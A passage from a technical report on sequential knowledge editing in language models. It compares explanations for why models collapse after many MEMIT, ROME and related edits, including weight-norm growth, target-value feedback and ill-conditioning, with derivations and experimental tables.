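λ_pΔK_0K_0ᵀ + (ΔK_1 − R)K_1ᵀ + λ_nΔ = 0

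and collecting the terms in Δ gives

Δ = RK_1ᵀ(λ_pK_0K_0ᵀ + K_1K_1ᵀ + λ_nI)⁻¹

This is MEMIT's solution with λ_nI added inside the inverse. The CounterFact experiments use a λ_n of 10 for GPT2-XL and Llama 2, and 20 for Llama 3.

A small example shows the benefit and drawback of the penalty. Let λ_pK_0K_0ᵀ have 1,000 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let the new fact's key be (1, 1). Plain MEMIT inserts 91% of the required change δ, almost entirely through the second coordinate. Adding the penalty with λ_n = 10 makes the update about a tenth as large, but inserts only 9% of δ. Edits with real keys, which have thousands of coordinates, usually lose much less of δ, but the trade-off remains. As Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, a high enough penalty would preserve the model perfectly but make it impossible to edit.

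The example also shows why success with this penalty would not prove that the norm causes the damage. The penalty limits the size of the update, but it also makes the matrix inside the inverse, leaving out the new fact's own term, much better conditioned. The matrix's diagonal entries go from 1,000 and 0.1 to 1,010 and 10.1, so the ratio between them falls from 10,000 to 100.

The penalty also does not directly limit total growth, because each sequential update starts from the latest weights and the penalty applies to each step rather than to the distance from the original model. Penalizing that distance would add −λ_n(W_(n−1) − W_0) to the right-hand side, before the inverse, and this term would pull the matrix back towards its original state. The published solution has no such term. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* makes a related criticism, that limits on individual updates leave the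 cause of the growth in place.

### Early stopping and the norm penalty compared

ENCORE combines the penalty with a second change to address overfitting. The gradient descent that finds the target value usually continues long after the model has started giving the new answer. The unedited Llama 3 gave correct answers to CounterFact questions with an average probability of 0.49. After editing, it gave the new answers with a probability of 0.77 for MEMIT and 0.99 for EMMET, a version of ROME that handles batches. Gupta and colleagues stop the descent when the new answer becomes the most probable next token in all the contexts used for the edit, or a few steps later. For MEMIT, this lowered the average probability to 0.41 and cut the time per edit from 8.7 seconds to 3.3.

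They tested each change separately and then both together. These are the scores after 10,000 sequential CounterFact edits:

| Model and method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 81.0 | 64.7 | 61.0 | 443 |
| with early stopping | 88.4 | 70.8 | 65.9 | 542 |
| with norm penalty | 90.9 | 81.3 | 59.7 | 540 |
| with both (ENCORE) | 92.6 | 82.6 | 60.4 | 560 |
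| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 49.7 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 373 |
| with early stopping | 65.8 | 57.6 | 50.3 | 561 |
| with norm penalty | 85.7 | 77.1 | 58.5 | 367 |
| with both (ENCORE) | 88.8 | 78.2 | 60.1 | 524 |

On Llama 3, plain MEMIT left the model at chance. The norm penalty raised efficacy by 36 points, and early stopping raised it by 16. But with the penalty alone, the model's text was still as repetitive as the collapsed model's, while early stopping alone restored fluency. The penalty therefore improved the edits without fully restoring the model, which is hard to explain if the growing norm is the only problem.

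The penalty preserved general ability for much longer than plain MEMIT or early stopping did, though its effect also depended on the model. It accounted for most of the gain on Llama 2, but Llama 3 needed both the penalty and early stopping to keep its scores through 10,000 edits. With ENCORE the norms grew much less, and each layer's share stayed close to its share in the unedited model, as the importance-hacking account predicts.

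Early stopping may also slow the growth of the norm, as the penalty does, because every update is proportional to the residual δ and stopping the descent sooner probably leaves δ shorter. The benefit of the penalty varies with the dataset. On zsRE, MEMIT still had an efficacy of 96.5 on Llama 3 after 10,000 edits without the penalty, but 90.4 with it.

### Methods that the penalty does not help

Gupta and colleagues admit that the penalty does much less for EMMET and AlphaEdit, and they offer no theoretical reason for the difference. On Llama 2, EMMET had an efficacy of 93.9 and a neighborhood score of 58.1 without the penalty. With λ_n = 20, efficacy stayed about the same, but the neighborhood score fell to 54.4 and general ability got worse. With λ_n = 100, efficacy fell to 90.4 and general ability was no better than without the penalty.

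The formulas suggest an explanation for EMMET. MEMIT may leave out part of δ when the penalty on the full change is large, but EMMET has to insert all of it, so the penalty can only move the change into other directions. In the first section's example, an exact edit disturbed the value for the heavily used key (1, 0) by only 1% of δ. As λ_n grows, that disturbance rises towards 50%, while the norm of the update falls by less than a third. A smaller norm is therefore not always safer, because the penalty can shrink the update slightly while doing much more damage to ordinary outputs. This damage would also explain the lower neighborhood scores.

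AlphaEdit differs because its formula already penalizes the size of the update, but the norm still doubled. AlphaEdit also damaged Llama 3 with far less norm growth than MEMIT produced. After 10,000 edits, its efficacy was 72.7 and its neighborhood score was 52.9. Early stopping raised the efficacy to 88.4. If models break at a threshold norm, that threshold must differ between methods, so it would have to depend on something other than the norm.

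### Other ways to keep the norm stable

Better support for the norm account comes from a simpler intervention. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* leaves the update formula alone and rescales each target value, v_new, to the typical length of target values in the unedited model. The direction of the vector stays the same. On Llama 3, this kept the norm much closer to its starting point and delayed collapse for all four methods in the comparison, where collapse means that the combined edit score falls to 60 or below:

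| Method on Llama 3 8B | Edits before collapse | With rescaled values |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 400 | 1,500 |
| PRUNE | 400 | 1,500 |
| RECT | 400 | 1,400 |
| AlphaEdit | 4,000 | none in about 21,000 |

PRUNE and RECT restrict each update after computing it. When the researchers made 1,000 edits to separate copies of the model, MEMIT's efficacy was 98.2 with or without rescaling, so weaker individual edits explain little of why rescaling keeps the model working for longer. Even with rescaling, MEMIT eventually collapsed at a point where AlphaEdit without rescaling still worked, so controlling the length of the values removes only part of the problem.

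Sequential updates that reproduce the result of batch editing also keep the norm nearly stable. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* applied such a version of MEMIT to Qwen3 8B, one fact at a time. Between 1,000 and 10,000 CounterFact edits, the norms of the five edited layers rose by 4% to 25%, and MMLU accuracy fell only from 72.5% to 70.5%. With a version of MEMIT that protects the keys of earlier edits but does not match batch editing, the norm jumped at around 6,000 edits, at the same time as edit scores and sentiment-classification accuracy fell sharply.

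The timing fits the norm explanation, but this method also makes later edits account properly for earlier ones, and the stable norm could be a by-product of that. *The Labyrinth and the Thread* argues for this reading. Its mathematical analysis shows that sequential and one-time editing are equivalent for a broad class of objectives, and its experiments suggest that many common penalties and constraints are unnecessary once the updates account for all accumulated edits. If so, ENCORE's penalty may partly compensate for a badly formulated sequence of updates. Other repairs are similarly ambiguous. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that protecting a matrix's main singular directions also restrains the growth of its norm.

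### Harmless growth in ordinary fine-tuning

Growing norms do not always harm a model. Gupta, Fang and colleagues examined checkpoints of Llama 2 7B from three kinds of further training. The first was continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens of Python code. The other two used 110,000 programming questions and answers, one updating all the weights directly and the other using LoRA, which learns a low-rank change to each matrix. The norms of the attention and feed-forward matrices rose in all three cases, but the models did not break down as they do after editing.

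Their explanation is that all these matrices grow together, whereas editing enlarges a few and leaves the rest fixed. This could matter because the final normalization removes changes in the length of the final sum but not in its direction. If every term in the sum doubles in length, the sum does too, but it points the same way. If only the terms from layers 4 to 8 become longer, the direction changes. The claim therefore has to be that some layers grow out of proportion to others, and measuring only the edited matrix cannot support it.

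This is a plausible refinement, but the fine-tuning results do not test it. Unlike editing, ordinary training adjusts all the layers towards a common goal, so later layers can adapt to changes in earlier ones, which could also explain the results. To separate the two explanations, one would have to enlarge the unedited matrices in proportion to the edited ones, without further training, and see whether general ability came back. Disproportion alone may also not be enough to cause the damage. Anand found that a perturbation with the same norm as MEMIT's edits did not reproduce the change in the model's confidence that the edits had caused.

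### Hidden states that shrink after ROME

A second observation is harder to reconcile with importance hacking. Gupta, Fang and colleagues ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through GPT2-XL before and after editing it with ROME, and measured the length of the hidden state after each layer. Up to layer 17, where ROME makes its edits, the length did not change. In later layers the hidden state shrank as edits accumulated, and after 2,000 edits it was about half its original length at layer 40. If an edited layer were adding ever longer vectors to the hidden state, it should grow.

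They also tested whether the hidden states had moved. For every pair of layers in the unedited model, they trained a linear classifier to identify which layer a hidden state came from. The classifiers were almost always right, so each layer's hidden states occupy a recognizable region. On the edited model, the classifiers' accuracy began to fall immediately after layer 17. After 2,000 edits, hidden states from some layers had moved so far that the classifiers assigned them to other layers.

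Gupta, Fang and colleagues use the ENCORE measurements to explain the shrinkage. In their account, the edited layers' outputs grow while the outputs of later layers shrink, and both changes increase the edited layers' share of the hidden state. The hidden state can shrink in this way even though the edited layers' outputs grow. For example, if all outputs point the same way, an edited layer might supply 5 units of the hidden state's length out of 100. If its output doubles to 10 while everything else falls from 95 to 40, the hidden state's length halves to 50 and the edited layer's share rises from 5% to 20%.

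But this defense changes the explanation. In the example, the edited layer adds 5 units and the other layers lose 55, so most of the damage comes from the other layers failing to produce their normal outputs, not simply from being drowned out. The published shares don't show which effect is larger, because a layer's share rises whether its own output grows or the others shrink. The evidence also comes from different experiments, with the shrinking hidden states observed in GPT2-XL after 2,000 ROME edits and the 85% share in Llama 3 after 10,000 MEMIT edits.

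A likelier explanation for GPT2-XL is that the edits turn the hidden state in an unfamiliar direction. Each later layer normalizes the hidden state first, so its output depends mainly on the direction and hardly at all on the length. If the direction is unlike any the layer received in training, the output may well be weaker than usual. This is close to Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli's original idea that the layers become incompatible, and the classifier results support it. ROME's coding fault may also have contributed. Unless the researchers used the repaired code, 2,000 random CounterFact edits to GPT2-XL would include about seven disabling ones.

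The norm could still be the ultimate cause if larger values change the hidden state's direction. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* provides some evidence that they do. After 500 MEMIT edits, the edited layer's hidden representations of 1,000 unrelated prompts had spread out and moved far from their original positions. With rescaled values, they stayed close to those positions. So, at least for MEMIT, controlling the length of the values also prevents much of the change in direction.

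Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found a more specific way that a strong signal in one layer causes problems in later ones. To identify weights that different edits have in common, they trained a single mask that sets the same entries of the edited matrix to zero for every fact. On GPT2-XL, removing 10% of the entries reversed 82% of ROME edits that were not used to train the mask. This brought back the original facts, so the edits had suppressed them without erasing them. Applying the mask before editing lowered the success rate of edits from 98% to 38%.

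They traced the suppression to attention. The edited layer adds an amplified signal to the hidden state, attention modules in later layers focus on it too heavily, and the original fact no longer reaches the output. This supports the idea that edits succeed by overpowering other parts of the model, and it shows that the process starts with the first edit. However, the signal can act by changing what later layers attend to, without dominating the final sum. The same entries also seem to cause some of the damage. ROME edits raised GPT2-XL's perplexity from 17.8 to an average of 44.5, and the mask lowered it to 25.7.

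## How fast the norm of an edited matrix grows

The norm explanation must explain why a model works for hundreds of edits and then fails quite suddenly. If each edit added about the same amount to the norm, the failure would have to come from a sharp threshold somewhere else in the model. Accelerating growth would make a sudden failure easier to explain, because late edits would add far more than early ones.

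Two 2026 analyses disagree about how fast the norm grows. Mingda Liu and colleagues derive exponential growth in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*. Bingqing Liu and colleagues prove in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (November 2026) that the norm grows at most linearly, and more slowly if the editor takes earlier edits into account. The results differ because the two groups make different assumptions about the target values.

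### How one edit changes the norm

In the simplest case C is the identity matrix, and an edit changes W by

ΔW = (v_new − v_old)kᵀ / ‖k‖²

where v_old = Wk is the value the matrix returned before the edit. The squared norm after any update is ‖W‖² + 2⟨W, ΔW⟩ + ‖ΔW‖². Here the last term equals ‖v_new − v_old‖²/‖k‖². The middle term equals 2(v_new − v_old)ᵀv_old/‖k‖², because ⟨W, ukᵀ⟩ = uᵀWk for any vector u. Adding the two cancels the products of v_new with v_old and leaves

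‖W_n‖² = ‖W_(n−1)‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²

The edit changes how the matrix maps one input direction, that of k, so the norm rises if the new value is longer than the old one and falls if it is shorter. For example, the earlier matrix with 4 and 3 on its diagonal has a norm of 5 and maps the key (1, 0) to (4, 0). If an edit maps that key to (0, 2) instead, the squared norm falls from 25 to 25 − 16 + 4 = 13, and the norm falls to about 3.6.

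Bingqing Liu and colleagues observed such falls when they recorded the norm after every edit to GPT2-XL, GPT-J and Llama 3. The norm fluctuated, most strongly in GPT-J, and sometimes dropped sharply from one edit to the next. Gupta and colleagues saw the norm rise at every update in the ENCORE experiments, but each update contained 100 facts, so the effect of a few short values would not have shown.

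Over many edits the norm still rises, so new values are longer than old ones on average. This is likely because the search for a target starts at v_old and adds whatever vector makes the model give the new answer, and adding a vector perpendicular to v_old always produces a longer vector.

In practice, editors use a C estimated from text. Mingda Liu and colleagues show that the identity then holds for WC^(1/2) in place of W, with kᵀC⁻¹k in place of ‖k‖². Since C = E[k′k′ᵀ], the squared norm of WC^(1/2) is E‖Wk′‖², the average squared length of the matrix's outputs on ordinary text. This is arguably a better quantity to track than the norm of W, because importance hacking depends on the length of a layer's outputs.

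The Frobenius norm of W itself can rise even when the new value is shorter than the old one and the average squared length of ordinary outputs falls. Let C = diag(100, 1), let W be the single row (2, 0), and let an edit change the value for the key (1, 1) from 2 to 0. The new row is about (1.98, −1.98). Its norm has risen from 2 to 2.8, while the average squared length of ordinary outputs has fallen from 400 to 396.

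### Feedback from the weights to the target values

The identity alone does not make growth accelerate. For that, the gap between new and old values has to widen as the weights grow, and Mingda Liu and colleagues found that it does. At several checkpoints in a run of edits, they averaged the squared lengths of old and new values over a sample of facts and plotted the averages against ‖W‖². Both followed roughly straight lines:

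E‖v_new‖² ≈ s_new‖W‖² + b_new

E‖v_old‖² ≈ s_old‖W‖² + b_old

The slope s_new was consistently larger than s_old. The keys hardly varied in length, so 1/‖k‖² is close to a constant, c. The result is a feedback loop in which a larger matrix returns longer values, the search for a target starts from those values and ends at even longer ones, and writing the target into the matrix enlarges it again.

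Putting the fitted lines into the identity gives

E‖W_n‖² ≈ g E‖W_(n−1)‖² + c(b_new − b_old), with g = 1 + c(s_new − s_old)

The factor g is greater than 1. With α = (b_new − b_old)/(s_new − s_old), the constant term equals (g − 1)α, so each edit multiplies E‖W‖² + α by g. After n edits,

E‖W_n‖² ≈ gⁿ‖W_0‖² + α(gⁿ − 1)

This growth is exponential if ‖W_0‖² + α is positive, that is, if new values are already longer than old ones at the start.

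Suppose α is zero and g is 1.002. The squared norm grows 7.4-fold in 1,000 edits and 54-fold in 2,000, so the norm itself grows 2.7-fold and then 7.4-fold. The first 100 edits add about a tenth of the original norm, and the last 100 of the 2,000 add about seven tenths. Because the percentage growth is constant, the curve has no point at which a model should break. Failure would still need a threshold, such as the point where the edited layers outweigh the others, but the norm would approach it at an increasing rate.

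For MEMIT on Llama 3 and GPT-J, Mingda Liu and colleagues found that the logarithm of ‖W_n‖/‖W_0‖ did rise along nearly straight lines. An independent series from Zhang and colleagues, for layer 3 of GPT-J, departs from this pattern later on. The last column extends the growth rate of the first 2,000 edits:

| MEMIT edits to GPT-J | Measured norm | Norm at a constant exponential rate |
|---|---|---|
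| 0 | 106 | 106 |
| 2,000 | 5,590 | 5,590 |
| 4,000 | 8,650 | 296,000 |
| 6,000 | 13,012 | 16 million |
| 8,000 | 13,872 | 830 million |
| 10,000 | 20,947 | 44 billion |

After the first 2,000 edits the norm grew unevenly, by an average of about 3,800 per 2,000 edits, which is far closer to linear growth. This does not refute the feedback loop, because MEMIT on GPT-J collapsed at 1,600 edits in Mingda Liu and colleagues' experiments, and the search for a target may behave quite differently in a collapsed model. But it does mean the fitted lines can't be extended past the collapse.

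In the same series, the growth was also uneven within the matrix. In the first 2,000 edits the Frobenius norm rose 53-fold, while the sum of the entries' absolute values only doubled. Both measures would have risen by the same factor if all the entries had grown in proportion, so a tiny share of the entries must account for nearly all the growth in the norm.

### Fixing the length of target values

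Norm-anchor scaling, the rescaling method that Mingda Liu and colleagues propose, breaks the loop by giving every target value the same length τ:

v_new ← τ v_new / ‖v_new‖

They set τ to the root-mean-square length of the target values for 1,000 random facts in the unedited model. It is about 5.3 for Llama 3 and 63 for GPT-J. With the length fixed, s_new is zero and b_new is τ², so the recursion becomes

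E‖W_n‖² ≈ (1 − c s_old) E‖W_(n−1)‖² + c(τ² − b_old)

In their measurements, c s_old lay between 0 and 1, so the squared norm approaches the limit (τ² − b_old)/s_old rather than growing indefinitely. When the squared norm is above this limit, the old values are longer than τ on average, and replacing them with values of length τ reduces the norm. When it is below the limit, edits increase the norm. If the limit were 1.5 times the original squared norm, the norm could rise by at most about 22%.

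This limit describes average behaviour, not the worst case, because it requires old values to get longer as the matrix grows. If the matrix returned zero for every new key, each edit would add τ²/‖k‖² to the squared norm, and the norm would keep growing in proportion to √n.

The exact value of τ matters little. Mingda Liu and colleagues got a τ of 4.6 when they set it from the 10% of sampled facts with the shortest target values, and 6.0 when they used the 10% with the longest. Across all the values they tried, the combined edit score on Llama 3 after 4,000 edits stayed between 83.0 and 83.9. This is consistent with the benefit coming from keeping the length fixed rather than from finding an ideal length.

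Limits on each change are less effective at breaking the loop. MEMIT caps the length of δ relative to the hidden state, so the cap rises if the edited layers' outputs lengthen the hidden state. ENCORE's penalty makes each update smaller but doesn't fix the length of the value the matrix finally returns. On a stream of edits from Wikidata, ENCORE collapsed after about 25,000 edits without rescaling, but still worked at 32,541 with rescaling.

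In a further experiment, Mingda Liu and colleagues changed only the order of the edits. They ranked 4,000 CounterFact facts by the size of the change MEMIT makes to the unedited model for each one. After 300 edits, MEMIT's combined score was 51.5 with the largest changes first and 84.9 with the smallest first. With rescaling, both orders scored about 91. This links the timing of collapse to the size of the changes, but it doesn't show that growth is exponential, because large changes at the start would bring any running total to a threshold sooner.

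### The batch-equivalent update

Bingqing Liu and colleagues control the norm in another way, by making a sequence of edits arrive at the same weights as batch editing. Write δ⁰ = v − W_0k for the change that a fact requires of the original matrix. Batch editing the first j facts gives W_j = W_0 + D_j, where

D_j = B_jA_j⁻¹, A_j = C_0 + Σk_ik_iᵀ, B_j = Σδ⁰_ik_iᵀ

A new fact with key k adds kkᵀ to A_j and δ⁰kᵀ to B_j. Since B_j = D_jA_j, the new solution must satisfy

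D_(j+1)A_(j+1) = D_jA_j + δ⁰kᵀ = D_j(A_(j+1) − kkᵀ) + δ⁰kᵀ

Multiplying by the inverse of A_(j+1) gives the update:

D_(j+1) = D_j + (δ⁰ − D_jk)kᵀA_(j+1)⁻¹

The term D_jk is what earlier edits contribute to the value for the new key. The update adds only the rest of the required change, so it never adds the same change twice. The editor doesn't need a list of past facts. For each edited layer of Llama 3, it stores the original matrix and one square matrix, which together take about 1 GB.

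*Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) develops a related recursion that also penalizes the distance from W_0, which ENCORE's penalty does not. In the notation above, the extra penalty adds a multiple of the identity matrix to A_j.

The recursion matches batch editing perfectly only in exact arithmetic. On Qwen3 8B, after 10,000 facts from CounterFact, 91.3% of edits succeeded both with batch editing and with a version of the recursion that recalculated D_j from the stored sums at every step. A version that updated the weights and the inverse recursively reached 81.2% because rounding errors built up. The equivalence also requires fixed keys and residuals, but in MEMIT's usual procedure, changing one layer alters the keys that reach the next.

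### Linear, logarithmic and constant bounds

For their theorem, Bingqing Liu and colleagues assume that no key is longer than some fixed L_k and no residual longer than some fixed L_δ. The norm then has a different upper bound for each kind of editor:

| Editor | Most that the norm can rise in t edits |
|---|---|
| Ignores earlier edits | t L_δ / (2√λ_min) |
| Protects the keys of earlier edits | (1 + log t) L_δL_k / a |
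| Batch-equivalent | L_δL_k / a |

Here λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of C_0, and a measures how well the edited keys cover the input space. The linear bound comes from bounding each edit separately. With z = C_0^(−1/2)k, the vector that multiplies δ has length at most ‖z‖/(√λ_min(1 + ‖z‖²)), and x/(1 + x²) is at most 1/2. Each edit therefore adds at most L_δ/(2√λ_min) to the norm, however many edits came before.

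An editor such as AlphaEdit includes the keys of earlier edits in the matrix that it inverts. If those keys cover every input direction, this matrix grows in proportion to t, and the change at edit t is at most L_δL_k/(at). The total change after t edits is therefore at most (L_δL_k/a)(1 + log t). For the batch-equivalent update, the residuals and keys each contribute a factor of at most √t and the inverse contributes 1/(at), so the bound does not grow with t. Shrinking each update after computing it, as PRUNE and RECT do, does not change how fast the bound grows.

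A matrix with a single entry illustrates how much these rates differ. Let every key and C_0 equal 1, and let every residual equal δ. An editor that ignores earlier edits adds δ/2 each time, for a total of 5,000δ after 10,000 edits. An editor that protects earlier keys adds δ/(t + 1) at edit t, for a total of about 8.8δ after the same number of edits. The batch-equivalent total is just below δ.

The logarithmic and constant bounds require more edits than the experiments contained, at least for Llama 3. Its keys have 14,336 coordinates, but 10,000 edits can cover at most 10,000 directions, so the coverage a is zero and the bounds are infinite. The argument behind the linear bound still limits the batch-equivalent rise to √t L_δ/(2√λ_min), which grows much more slowly than a linear bound but is not constant.

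The measured norms also look less flat than a constant bound might suggest. In layer 8 of Qwen3 8B, the batch-equivalent norm was 191 after 1,000 CounterFact edits and rose by two or three with each further thousand, reaching 214 at 10,000 without levelling off. This growth is harmless at this scale and consistent with a ceiling far above the measured values, but the curve is not enough to locate one.

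### Bounded residuals or growing targets

The theorem's most important assumption is that residuals have a fixed maximum length. With C = I, an edit changes the matrix by an amount of size ‖δ‖/‖k‖, so

‖W_n‖ ≤ ‖W_(n−1)‖ + ‖δ_n‖ / ‖k_n‖

If ‖δ‖ stays below a fixed limit and keys keep about the same length, the norm can grow at most linearly with the number of edits. If ‖δ‖ can rise in proportion to ‖W‖, each edit can multiply the norm by a constant factor, so the norm can grow exponentially.

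The one-entry matrix makes the difference concrete. A residual is the gap between the target and the current output, so a constant residual means that the target moves ahead by the same amount whenever the matrix approaches it. Other rules for the target produce other rates:

| Target value | Editor that ignores earlier edits | Editor that protects earlier keys |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Settles at the target | Settles at the target |
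| Current output plus a constant | Linear growth | Logarithmic growth |
| Current output times 1 + p | Exponential growth | Growth like t to the power p |

The batch-equivalent update belongs in the first row. Its term δ⁰ − D_jk equals v − W_jk, the residual from the current weights, so the update has the same form as one from an editor that protects earlier keys. But it takes v from the original model, while sequential editors normally search for v in the latest one. The same formula can therefore give a logarithmic or a constant bound, depending on which model v comes from.

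Mingda Liu and colleagues' fitted lines correspond to the last row. For editors that ignore earlier edits, their account of the period before collapse is better supported, because they measured how target values change with the weights, whereas Bingqing Liu and colleagues assumed a limit on the residuals. The latter partly concede the point. Their own curves include the jump at around 6,000 edits for MEMIT with protection for earlier keys, which logarithmic growth cannot produce. They say the limits on keys and residuals may scale with the weights near collapse. But limits that rise with the weights no longer restrict the growth, so the theorem is of little use for the period when the model fails.

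The feedback loop also doesn't easily explain the jump in the norm, because it would produce smooth growth, like a power of t. The collapse may come first and cause the jump, since a failing model may need a much longer target before it gives the new answer.

Earlier analyses relied on assumptions that avoided the problem. According to Bingqing Liu and colleagues, the analyses behind PRUNE and a similar method, SPHERE, treat edits individually, while the analysis behind HSE, an editor that protects past edits, assumes that the keys are perpendicular. With C = I, perpendicular keys would remove much of the feedback, because no edit would change the value that the matrix returns for a later key.

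Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, prove that protecting earlier keys leads to a smaller total change than ignoring them, but they do not derive a growth rate. They assume that no two updates point in opposing directions (⟨ΔW_i, ΔW_j⟩ ≥ 0). Under that assumption, the distance from W_0 could never shrink, which seems inconsistent with large drops in the norm after it has grown well beyond its original size.

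In their experiments on Llama 3, they also replaced the keys of past edits with keys from randomly chosen facts. This slowed the growth somewhat but lowered edit success. Part of the benefit of protecting past edits therefore comes from using the right keys, not just from adding a larger matrix to the formula.

In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied editors such as UltraEdit and RLEdit, which compute updates from gradients and standardize each gradient with a running mean and standard deviation. They prove that the updates stay bounded, but they too assume that the average squared gradient stays below a fixed limit for all possible weights. Their experiments are more informative on this question. Removing the standardization made the editors collapse on Llama 3. When it was kept, later edits worked better after a full run of earlier edits than when editing began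 halfway through the sequence. Like norm-anchor scaling, standardization stops the scale of the signal from following the scale of the weights.

### Measuring how residuals change

The straight-line fits do not completely rule out bounded residuals. The gap ‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖² equals ‖δ‖² + 2δᵀv_old. If δ had a fixed length and always pointed partly along v_old, this gap would grow in proportion to ‖W‖, not ‖W‖², and the norm would grow linearly. The two are hard to tell apart over a short range, because a straight line in ‖W‖² fits a quantity proportional to ‖W‖ with an R² of about 0.99 while the norm doubles.

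A direct test would record ‖δ‖ and ‖W‖ at every edit before the collapse, on a run long enough for ‖W‖ to grow severalfold. A flat ‖δ‖ would support the linear bound, and a ‖δ‖ that rises in proportion to ‖W‖ would support exponential growth. With a realistic C, the test should use the average length of ordinary outputs in place of ‖W‖.

Changing the source of the targets would test the cause. Bingqing Liu and colleagues came close to this test with 10,000 edits to Qwen3 8B, using their update with MEMIT's usual procedure for editing several layers. When they found each target in the original model, 89.7% of CounterFact edits succeeded, compared with 93.8% when they found it in the latest edited model. On zsRE the figures were 88.8% and 98.3%. Taking targets from an edited model therefore does not always lead to collapse, at least when the update accounts for all earlier edits and starts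 from W_0.

The comparison covered edit scores but not norms, and it left out editors that do not account for earlier edits, for which the feedback should be strongest. If growing targets drive the norm growth, then the growth under plain MEMIT should stop accelerating when the targets come from the original model and the update formula stays the same. If the norm still grew exponentially, something else would have to be the cause.

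## The case that ill-conditioning and damaged singular directions cause the damage

The Frobenius norm measures how large an edited matrix has become, but not how its individual singular values and directions have changed. Several research groups argue that these changes matter more than size. In 2024 one group attributed the degradation to a rising condition number κ, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest. Researchers have since mostly attributed it to damage to the directions that the matrix stretches most.

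### A bound on how far a key would have to move

In *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) consider facts that an edit should leave alone. Before the edit, W maps such a fact's key k to the value v. The edited matrix, W̃ = W + ΔW, maps k to something slightly different. They ask how far the key would have to move for W̃ to return v again. Nothing in the model makes this adjustment, so they take a large required shift to mean that the model has lost the fact.

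Their theorem comes from perturbation theory, the study of how small changes to a matrix affect the solutions of its equations. In the theorem, ‖W‖ means the largest singular value of W, not its Frobenius norm. The pseudoinverse W† picks out the shortest of all the keys that W maps to a given value. With k = W†v and k̃ = W̃†v, the theorem gives

‖k̃ − k‖ / ‖k‖ ≤ κ̂‖E₁₁‖/‖W‖ + Ψ(κ̂E₁₂/‖W‖) + κ̂²(‖E₁₂‖/‖W‖)(g(v)/η + ‖E₂₁‖/‖W‖)

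The three E's are blocks of the update ΔW:

- E₁₁ acts on input directions that W uses and changes outputs that W can produce.
- E₁₂ changes the same outputs but acts on input directions that W ignores.
- E₂₁ acts on input directions that W uses and adds outputs that W cannot produce.

The function Ψ(F) is ‖F‖/√(1 + ‖F‖²), η is ‖W‖‖k‖/‖v‖, and g(v) compares the part of v that W cannot produce with the part that it can. The important quantity is κ̂ = ‖W‖‖W̃₁₁⁻¹‖, where W̃₁₁ is the block of the edited matrix in the same position as E₁₁.

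A second theorem bounds κ̂ in terms of the ordinary condition number κ. If γ = 1 − κ‖E₁₁‖/‖W‖ is positive, then κ̂ ≤ κ/γ. Every term of the bound on the shift contains κ̂, so Ma and colleagues conclude that a larger κ allows a larger shift.

They then measured κ while editing Llama 2 7B with ROME, MEND and MEMIT. κ rose with all three methods, fastest after many edits, and steep rises often came with rapid losses of general ability. In their account, each edit leaves the matrix worse conditioned, so the 201st edit probably disturbs the model much more than the first. That would help explain why forgetting starts slowly and then speeds up.

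### Shrinking the accumulated update

The increase in κ came from one end of the range. The largest singular value of the edited matrix kept rising, while the smallest hardly changed. Ma and colleagues traced the large values to the sum of all the updates, whose own largest singular value grew as follows:

| Method on Llama 2 7B | 10 edits | 50 edits | 100 edits | 200 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
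| MEMIT | 7.5 | 15.6 | 23.4 | 935 |
| ROME | 7.3 | 11.4 | 15.6 | 57.6 |
| MEND | 14.1 | 75.5 | 127.9 | 191.0 |

Their method, PRUNE, therefore leaves W alone and shrinks this sum. If a singular value σ̂ of the sum exceeds σ_max, the largest singular value of W, PRUNE replaces it with

σ_max + log_α(σ̂/σ_max)

The base α is between 1.2 and e, depending on the model and method. The singular directions and all the smaller singular values stay the same. If σ_max were 10 and α were e, MEMIT's singular value of 935 would become about 14.5.

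Ma and colleagues argue that even such a drastic cut does not erase the edits, because much of the growth is redundant. In their extreme example, someone inserts Biden as the US president N times. If every repetition adds the same update, the largest singular value becomes N times larger, although the model has learned only one fact. With a fixed target, however, ROME's formula would not keep adding the same update, because the update is proportional to the residual, which is zero once the fact is in place. The example works only if each new search sets a more extreme target, which is the kind of feedback that Mingda Liu and colleagues later measured.

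In the experiments, PRUNE helped considerably over a few hundred edits. After 100 zsRE edits with MEMIT, Llama 2's scores on reasoning, summarization, question answering and inference fell almost to zero, but with PRUNE they stayed close to the unedited model's. PRUNE helped much less with MEND, which alone had damaged the model by 10 edits. With PRUNE, the model held up for only about 20.

The next table shows results for ROME on ConceptEdit, a dataset of edits to the definitions of concepts instead of single facts. The question-answering scores are percentages of exact matches.

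| ROME edits to Llama 2 7B | Question answering | with PRUNE | Efficacy | with PRUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.5 | 23.4 | 49.2 | 75.7 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 25.3 | 55.4 | 56.5 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 21.5 | 28.3 | 46.2 |
| 200 | 0.0 | 22.2 | 10.1 | 35.8 |

PRUNE protected general ability much better than it protected earlier edits. Question answering stayed roughly level, while efficacy fell by half. Applying PRUNE several times during a run preserved the edits better than applying it once at the end. After 500 ROME edits to GPT2-XL, efficacy was 84.6 with repeated use and 56.8 with a single use. Bingqing Liu and colleagues found that, on longer runs, PRUNE and three similar restraints postponed collapse by only a few hundred edits.

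### The largest singular value cancels out of the bound

PRUNE's results show that shrinking the accumulated update helps, but they don't show that κ caused the damage, because cutting the large singular values also lowers the Frobenius norm. The theorem is meant to establish κ's role, but when simplified it depends on κ much less than it seems to. Ma and colleagues do not simplify it this way, so the analysis that follows is this report's own.

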